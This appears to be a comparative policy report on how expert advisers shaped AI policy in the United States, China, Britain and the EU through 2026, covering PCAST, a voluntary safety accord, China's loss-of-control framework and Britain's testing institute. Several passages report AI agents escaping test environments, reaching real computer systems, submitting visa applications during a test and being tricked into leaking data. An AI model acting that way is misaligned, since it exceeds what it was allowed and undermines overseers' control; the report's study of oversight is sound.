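Twelve of the 13 made their careers leading, founding or funding technology firms. The exception is Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, though he also co-founded a quantum computing company. Catz had served on the National Security Commission on AI.

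Buntz (2026), in *Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake in AI*, concluded that all 13 advisers had such a stake, but the details he gives support this for only 11. The 11 include the two energy executives, because data centres need electricity and Oklo has a deal to supply Meta with 1.2 gigawatts of nuclear power. Buntz names no AI holding for Martinis or for Friedberg, who invests in farming and biotechnology.

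Academic researchers were a majority on the two previous councils, with 19 of the 28 members on Biden's and 7 of the 13 on Trump's first, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that past industry members were usually their companies' heads of research or technology. Only two members of Trump's first council were chief executives.

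Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Altman and Musk were not on the list. Their companies still have allies on the council. Oracle has a partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years, and Andreessen's firm has invested in both OpenAI and Musk's xAI.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also not on the council. A month earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei told his staff that he thought the real reason was a lack of political loyalty to Trump, according to The Insider. Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic, so the company's financial interests are represented on the council, but Amodei's argument for slower development may not be.

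The council also had no biologist. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that this left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. The gap became more serious in October, when the task force asked the council to study biosecurity.

The White House promised more appointments "in the near future". It is unclear whether Trump has filled any of the council's other 11 seats or whether Huang still holds his. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports about his private life, including a relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry denied the allegation about her. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials, according to Business Standard's *How did US lawmakers react to Jensen Huang's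 return at Nvidia*.

CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported that Huang's clearance ended when he resigned and that the government had not restored it by 4 December. If he remains on the council without a clearance, he can't see classified evidence about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Has PCAST reported on AI?

PCAST almost certainly had not reported on AI risk by early December 2026. On 2 November, more than seven months after the appointments, the council was still preparing for its first meeting, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026). R&D World's *A science council without scientists* had predicted the first recommendations within 90 days of the appointments, or by late June.

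The council therefore played no part in the main AI decisions of 2026, such as the June order on voluntary testing or the September accord. It has had no influence on AI policy so far, although individual members have had a lot.

The council's lack of specialists may matter less than critics fear. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely write its reports. They could consult biologists and people who test AI models, but the members decide what to endorse. Readers of the finished report will have no easy way to tell whether the researchers reached a mild conclusion themselves or executives softened it.

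### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. The companies promised outside auditors and internal controls on their models. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Stan reported that the accord set no penalties or timetable. Trump has called it "morally binding".

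On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that would deal with the companies for the government. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

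The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The study it requested from PCAST covers cyber and biological risks, as well as "model control and accountability". This includes AI systems that act outside their instructions, a problem the companies had reported repeatedly since the summer.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided up the other work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the accord. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government about break-ins, failed safeguards and similar problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate being notified late. Their first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

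Companies have reasons to be wary of reporting their own failures to these officials. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and Michael works for the department that declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Clayton often compares AI to aviation, where the government long ago separated the job of collecting reports of mistakes from the job of punishing them. Pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and they gain some protection from penalties by doing so. If the task force offers companies nothing similar, they may report only what they expect to become public anyway.

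Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement carried by CNA (2026).

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
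| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are the task force's clearest achievement so far, because anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the board review is only an aim, and the companies will write their own minimum standards.

The accord resembles American law on company accounts, which Clayton knows well from his time running the Securities and Exchange Commission. Listed companies need internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. Congress made those rules much stricter in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from checking its books. Since then a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI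 companies have promised similar structures, but no public board inspects their auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for a false report. A California law does let the state seek fines from large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The accord is hard to credit to expert advice. Amodei had called for outside evaluators two weeks earlier, and Altman had agreed with him, but the summer's incidents and the coming election explain Trump's signature at least as well. The December dates are no easier to credit to expert advice. The task force asked for them, but a month earlier voters had elected a Congress more likely to impose binding rules, so the companies had good reason to look cooperative.

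### What the advice sped up and held back

In the United States, advice to speed up AI development has usually led to government spending or actions with legal force. Congress paid for chip factories and research computing, the administration licensed chip sales, and Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws. Advice to constrain American companies has led to voluntary documents: the 2023 risk framework, the Homeland Security board's guidelines and the accord.

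The binding constraints applied mostly to China. The National Security Commission on AI recommended limits on chipmaking machines to slow China down, and the United States and its allies made them enforceable. American advisers seem to have found it easier to persuade the government to hold back another country's AI than its own.

The main exception is the June 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which actually restricted an American company. None of the five bodies recommended them. The government can therefore restrict a frontier model quickly when the president wants it to, but it has done so without any public advice.

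The same adviser can also both constrain and accelerate AI development. Kupor wants companies to test models before release, and Clayton wants early warnings about failures, but both argue that the country must stay ahead in AI. Their task force's first meeting produced no new rules, so their advice on testing and warnings depends on companies agreeing to follow it.

### For and against industry advice and self-policing

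The administration's case for appointing executives starts from its goal for the council, which Sacks said would make recommendations "to ensure that America leads—and wins" in AI. People who have built the chips, data centres and power plants know what is slowing construction, and they can also act on advice. Zuckerberg, for example, can order Meta to share information about attacks, while a university scientist can only recommend that companies do so.

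The choice of members may also be less of a break with tradition than it looks. Kenny Evans, a Rice University historian of the council, told Nature that PCAST's membership had historically reflected the president's priorities and that this group was about what he would expect from Trump. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised Martinis and Su as outstanding in both science and technology.

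Trump defends self-policing by arguing that regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China. The accord also took effect much faster than a law could have. Congress might spend years writing rules for models that no longer exist by the time a bill passes, while six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. If the promises fail, the FTC can act under existing consumer protection law, and its investigation of two signatories makes that threat more credible.

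Critics object first to the members' financial interests. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." R&D World noted that Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google was fighting several federal competition cases. Nvidia also earned $7.9 billion from customers based in China in the three months to July 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue, so Huang has a large stake in any advice about export controls.

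Trump's order requires members of his science and technology advisory council to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*. The first 13 members come from several industries, but none is known mainly for studying AI risks, and most would lose money if the government slowed AI development.

The argument from expertise is sound in general but applies poorly to this council. Of the companies represented on it, only Google and Meta develop frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused most of the incidents that led to the new study, have no representatives. Most of the members know how to sell, power or finance AI, which helps them advise on speeding up its development but helps them little in judging whether a model will obey its instructions.

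The case for self-policing is stronger, at least for the next few months. The companies have promised outside audits that no federal law requires, and a voluntary audit is better than none. But the accord doesn't bind Microsoft, Amazon or any company founded next year, and a signatory that falls behind a competitor has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. Even if that auditor finds that a model's controls don't work, the accord doesn't penalise the company for releasing the model.

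## China

China's leaders rarely publish the advice they receive on AI, and no law makes them reply to it, so outsiders have to trace the wording of finished rules back to whoever used it first. Sheehan (2023) did this in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. He found that President Xi Jinping seemed to have set the direction of China's first binding AI rules but left the details to others.

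Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A new technology or event creates a problem, and the leadership's priorities determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks then argue over remedies, and finally ministries and party bodies write the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms began with the Communist Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose software chose each reader's stories. In 2020 a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists showed how delivery companies' algorithms endangered couriers. Within a year, after a public outcry, officials had added protections for such workers to the rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) also describes how technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes"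 with "deep synthesis" in a 2022 rule. Outsiders changed both rules, but both began with the party's own concern about online content.

### How expert views reach the leadership

The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, regularly holds study sessions where an invited scholar lectures and Xi then speaks. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. The official summary of the second session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The lecturer gets a rare chance to address the top leaders, but the leadership picks the topic and the speaker, and outsiders can't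 tell which of Xi's points came from the lecture.

Members of the national academies of sciences and engineering, known as academicians, can also send leaders confidential reports. In the most famous example, which predates China's AI policy, four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986 to urge investment in advanced technology. He approved the idea within days, and the resulting 863 Programme funded research for three decades. It is unclear whether any academician has sent Xi a similar letter about the dangers of AI.

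Academicians' public advice can stay close to existing government policy. After the government's annual work report called for better AI governance in 2026, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed measures to achieve it. One was clear labels on AI-generated content, on which China had already legislated (World Internet Conference, 2026).

Ministries also have their own expert committees. The science ministry set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019 under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Its members include Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In 2019 the committee published eight principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021 it added ethical norms requiring humans to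 keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it.

Neither document was binding, and the committee answered to the science ministry, which did not sign the early rules on algorithms and deep synthesis. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted them. The science ministry had more success with ethics reviews. It published a draft policy in July 2021, and the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a version in March 2022. China has since told companies and universities that develop AI to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. The committees must check that a system does not endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET's translation of the draft measures.

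State think tanks are closer to the officials who write rules. The most influential on AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry and has worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC needed such help because when its officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little technical detail that the companies resorted to metaphors. CAICT also assesses the safety of AI products and invited companies to register for its 2026 round, as Ding reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

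Legal scholars have drafted entire AI laws in response to the government's stated plans. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, and that August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). It proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk work. A rival draft from 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, by a group that included Zhang and Yang, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. Neither draft has become law so far. The legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no draft of its own, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

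Technical specialists probably have the most influence in standards committees, which turn broad policies into detailed instructions. The main committee for AI safety is TC260, which sets national cybersecurity standards. The CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Companies can also influence policy through the committee. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* reports that one draft is open for comment for 14 months, until September 2027, which gives the industry plenty of time to argue for lighter requirements.

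### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of the same experts wanted China to have a testing institute like those Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The next month, the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and several websites appeared that claimed to represent it.

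The resulting network of competitors, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted at an event beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues were surprised that it also includes an industrial development centre, and suggest that the centre may be there to balance the safety specialists. The best-known people behind the association are Xue, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

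CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with foreign institutes and advise the Chinese government, but it cannot give orders to companies. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

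Fu wrote that the association had government support but did not name a ministry. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has formally asked it for advice. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. (Concordia AI is a research group on AI safety with offices in Beijing and Singapore.)

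CnAISDA may already be losing its international role. Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation to replace it as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad, and that organisation was established in Shanghai in July 2026. Singer and colleagues think the association matters mainly because its launch raised the standing of the experts involved. The association was their idea, but the government probably backed it more because it wanted to take part in international discussions than because it shared their fear of catastrophe.

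### Loss of control: from expert papers to Xi's speech

The idea that people might lose control of AI is a good test of these channels because it has moved from specialist papers to a president's speech.

Chinese scientists began to discuss catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. Xi said in 2018 that China must keep AI "controllable", a year before Xue's committee included the word in its principles, so judging by the dates, the experts followed him. But Chinese officials use "controllable" to mean several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The committee's 2021 norms were clearer, stating that humans must always control AI. The experts seem to have given the leader's vague word a more specific meaning.

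Research on the subject then grew quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the six months to May 2024. Some tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". In July, Yao told the World AI Conference that humans were creating a new, far more powerful species and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing.

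In September 2024, TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations, under the CAC's guidance. The framework acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Chinese researchers had been testing for two of those four dangers months earlier. Foreign scientists had been writing about them for longer, and Chinese advisers follow foreign debates closely, so it is unclear from the overlap whose papers the drafters read. Still, experts seem to have led at this step, because no senior leader is known to have described the danger in such detail before.

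TC260 sharpened the warning in September 2025 with Version 2.0, which added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before seeking power and adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats this version as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers see AI risks. But the leaders TC260 was writing for had already asked for early warnings at the Politburo's April study session. The CAC's website later published an article in which an expert explained the principle and referred to threats to human survival. In that article, at least, the expert was justifying an existing policy.

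Chinese experts were also divided. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a late 2025 report that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. An official who wanted to do little about the risk could cite the think tank's report.

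Officials took more practical steps once AI agents became popular. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could trick the agent OpenClaw into leaking data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, and that the phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260, which had made agents one of its six safety priorities for the year, produced a 90-page report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

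In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The policy resembles the TC260 report, so the standards experts probably contributed to it. But OpenClaw, a popular agent, had been leaking files, which gave the ministries an urgent reason to act even if they didn't believe that AI might seek power.

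The government has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. Chinese standards already let developers commission outside safety assessments, NDTV reported, though the government has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). These measures closely matched those from the April 2025 study session. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He had raised the danger of losing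 control in January, but at a study session on future technologies in general.

Experts had been asking for human control for at least five years before the speech. It is less certain that Xi meant the same thing by it. Arcesati found no clear sign that China's leaders share many safety researchers' worry about AI pursuing goals of its own. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

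In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offered another explanation for the speech. In her view, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind the frontier. Now that the models are close to it, China has to take part in discussions of their risks if it wants to look like a credible leader. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

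Events abroad soon added to the pressure. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a CAC official, cited recent cases in which frontier models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, Global Times reported. Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 14 September with a revised list of risks, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). This was shortly before Xi's meeting with President Trump, but the first two versions were also released in September, so the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive.

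### Advice to speed up

Chinese scientists have also advised the government to speed up AI development, and their advice has brought more money and firmer targets. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study of "AI 2.0", led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, and its members urged the government to fund a major programme. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. That November the science ministry put Pan in charge of a committee to advise on carrying it out. The plan followed the scientists' advice and departed from earlier policy, but many Chinese officials had also been alarmed when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017.

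The AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through the whole economy. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The party later featured AI Plus prominently in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The planning agency that coordinates the programme also signed the May 2026 policy on agents, so the same officials are both promoting the technology and trying to contain it.

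Company founders can get better access to China's leaders than most safety researchers have. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its head, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Companies and scholars have also helped weaken proposed rules. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on chatbots required their output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After a lively public debate, the final version that July was much less strict and gave equal weight to development and safety. By then, reviving economic growth after the Covid-19 lockdowns was a priority, so the leadership already leaned towards what the critics wanted.

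Chinese developers still delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 until the CAC had finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect in August. This is the clearest case of Chinese regulation slowing the release of AI. The rules were mainly meant to control what chatbots said about politics.

Safety specialists disagree about whether to support open-weight models. Fu argued in 2025 that open models are easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was replying to Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report and fears that open release could lead to catastrophe. CAICT warned about the misuse of open models the same year.

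Xi sided with openness in his July 2026 speech. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, sees a commercial and strategic motive, because cheap open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She still expects stricter tests before release. China introduced new export controls on AI that autumn, but Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end open release.

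### Do the experts lead or supply reasons?

One view is that Chinese experts have real influence in private. Sheehan traced many provisions to think tanks and academics, and Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's members may be shaping the leadership's views. These experts kept warning about losing control of AI when officials cared mostly about political content. The leadership now uses some of their language, and ministries have begun to write rules about this risk.

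On the other view, experts supply reasons for what the leadership has already decided. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) stresses that the party's ambitions for AI severely constrain Chinese scientists and companies. Officials choose who lectures the Politburo, and university presidents are generally party officials. Experts who want to keep their access have good reason to present safety as a way to protect development. The government has no policy of slowing frontier development, and none of the bodies described here has publicly persuaded it to adopt one.

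The security services complicate both views. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. Safety researchers have called for similar monitoring, but China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen was worried about hostile propaganda, foreign spies and attacks on infrastructure. If China builds the platform, safety researchers and the security services could both claim credit for it. Officials would also have to decide whether to use it mainly to detect dangerous models or political dissent.

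The experts warned about loss of control before the policy changed, but the progress of Chinese models, the spread of agents and China's diplomatic ambitions explain the change about as well as their warnings do. There is stronger evidence that experts influence the wording and technical content of rules than that they influence the decision to make them. Experts seem able to keep an idea under discussion until the leadership takes up the subject, and to fill in the details once it has.

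The change in language has also done little to improve safety so far. Concordia AI's review of frontier models for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in it. Singer and colleagues relied partly on dozens of interviews, and experts who built an institution are likely to think it matters. Concordia AI organises forums at which some of the same experts speak. Each channel also hides the part that would settle the question:

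| Channel | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session | Topic, lecturer and an official summary | The lecture, the leaders' questions and how officials chose the speaker |
| Academicians' internal reports | Usually nothing | The text, who read it and any reply |
| Ministry expert committee | Published principles | Earlier drafts and disagreements |
| State think tank | Public reports and some test results | Studies written only for officials |
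| Scholars' draft laws | The full text | Whether government drafters use it |
| Standards committee | Drafts for comment and final standards | Why officials accepted or rejected an objection |

These gaps could lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate advisers' influence. Nobody abroad would hear about it if an academician talked Xi out of a dangerous project, or if he ignored an academician's warnings.

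The mandatory standard on agents may offer better evidence of expert influence, because the public can compare its drafts with experts' earlier proposals. The case will be much stronger if the standard requires expensive safeguards that companies opposed and that were not a response to a recent scandal. A standard that mainly protects data and keeps agents away from forbidden political content would fit the leadership's older priorities.

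## The United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, India and Canada

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models. Other governments must respond to a technology they mostly buy from abroad, and they have organised their advisers in very different ways. Britain hired experts into the civil service. The European Union gave an outside panel a legal means of issuing warnings, and France put people linked to its leading AI company on the committee that wrote its strategy.

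### Britain's taskforce and testing institute

In March 2023 the British government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and paid little attention to catastrophic risks. Over the following months, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By November the government had an AI testing institute.

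In June 2023 Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, an investor in dozens of AI start-ups, to chair a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million to spend. Two months earlier Hogarth had urged governments in a Financial Times essay to slow the race towards "God-like AI", so Sunak already knew Hogarth's views. The appointment looks more like a result of Sunak's concern about AI than a cause of it.

Hogarth later wrote that when he arrived, the technology department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

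Because AISI is part of the government, ministers get test results from their own staff, who can explain them in person. Ministers can also change what the institute works on. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not look at bias or freedom of speech.

No law requires companies to give AISI access to their models. Sunak announced in June 2023 that the three companies had promised early access, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading laboratories had yet to let AISI test models before release. Access later improved, and by 2026 AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it.

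### Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped Sunak organise the November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Clifford how AI could increase economic growth. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared in January 2025.

Nearly all of Clifford's 50 recommendations were meant to speed up AI development. He wanted the government to expand public computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, open up valuable public data and create "AI growth zones", where data centres would get power and planning permission faster. Regulators should report each year on how they had helped AI innovation. He also asked the government to keep supporting AISI and to help companies that check AI systems for others.

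The government replied to Clifford's 50 recommendations the same day, although no law required a reply. It answered each one, promised to take all 50 forward and accepted almost all without reservation. No government can consider 50 new proposals in a day, so officials must have seen them beforehand and may have negotiated the wording. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of Clifford's influence.

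The best evidence that Clifford influenced policy concerns computing power. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the previous government, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025, five months after Clifford's plan, it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. But the University of Edinburgh had also lobbied for the machine, and the government was worried about slow growth and had its own reasons to reconsider, so Clifford probably deserves only part of the credit.

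Copyright was harder. Clifford wanted British law to be at least as friendly to AI developers as the EU's, and ministers had already proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and members of the House of Lords strongly opposed the proposal, and ministers stopped calling it their preferred option. Clifford's endorsement had little influence against an organised group that expected to lose money.

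Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities when the plan came out, and left that summer. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, succeeded him. The prime minister had replaced an investor with a safety specialist, but the government kept its growth plan and still did not legislate. The prime minister's priorities seem to have mattered more than the adviser's leaning.

### Why Britain has a strong tester but no frontier AI law

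Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Kyle said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

Building AISI, accepting Clifford's plan and delaying the law did not force any AI company to do anything. Taxpayers fund AISI, which takes only some of developers' time and gives them a free list of weaknesses to fix. The action plan offers them land, power and data. A law would be the first of these policies to impose a burden on them.

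AISI may also have made a law seem less urgent, because ministers could say that they already had early access to the most important models. A law could make this access more secure, since companies can withdraw from voluntary agreements whenever they like. But it could also lead companies to delay releasing models in Britain, which has little leverage because it accounts for a small share of their sales. Legislating was also riskier because President Trump was hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies while Britain was trying to protect its trade with the United States.

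The advice the government received also depended on what it asked its advisers to do. Kyle asked Clifford about growth, and AISI reports on what models can do but does not recommend laws. Several parliamentary committees called for regulation, but nobody in the prime minister's circle had the job of designing and arguing for a frontier AI law.

### The EU's 2018 expert group

The EU usually keeps its scientific advisers further from officials than Britain does. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) traces this to the food scares of the 1990s, above all "mad cow disease". Until then, the same institutions often both judged how dangerous a food was and decided what to do about it, with advice from small groups of scientists who had ties to industry. After the public lost confidence in them, the EU separated the two jobs. Independent scientists at a new food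 safety authority would assess risks, and the European Commission would decide how to manage them.

Allegra also writes that the European authority relies on committees of scientists, most of whom have another job at a university, while the American Food and Drug Administration does much of the work with its own full-time specialists. AISI resembles the American agency in this respect, and the EU's present AI panel resembles the European authority.

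In June 2018 the Commission departed from the food safety model when it appointed the EU's first major advisory group on AI. The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members from companies, universities and campaign groups, and was led by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The Commission asked the group for ethical guidelines and for advice on policy and investment.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described its work in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. According to Metzinger, the chairman gently asked them to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry members and others then insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the guidelines mentioned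 only "critical concerns".

Metzinger called the result an example of "ethics washing", in which companies encourage ethical debate to delay binding law. He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. This is one participant's account, but a comparison of the drafts supports his main point, because the published text contains no red lines.

The red lines fared better in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024:

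| Proposed red line | 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A concern | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens by the state | A concern | Banned, for companies as well as governments |
| AI that people can no longer understand or control | A long-term concern that many members thought unrealistic | No ban, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |

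In its second report, in June 2019, the group had returned to the subject and called for a ban on scoring people on a mass scale. Its advice on that point came before the law and matched it.

Its seven requirements for trustworthy AI had a wider effect. A 2020 Commission policy paper used them as the starting point for a law, and the Act turned most of them into duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must ensure human oversight, accuracy, security, good data and clear documentation. The requirement about social and environmental wellbeing became mostly voluntary.

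The group passes only half of the influence test. Its list of requirements came first, and lawmakers visibly reused it. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the decision to replace them with a law came more from Ursula von der Leyen, who promised AI legislation in July 2019 while seeking election as Commission president, and from pressure by the European Parliament. As in China, experts supplied much of the content of a rule that politicians had decided to make. Some of that content has yet to take effect because the EU has delayed part of the Act.

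### The scientific panel and the qualified alert

The Act's scientific panel returned to the older European model of independent assessors. The Commission chose the panel's 60 members through an open call, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of them to come from the EU and three associated countries. Each EU member state and associated country should have at least one member if it has a qualified applicant, and no more than three.

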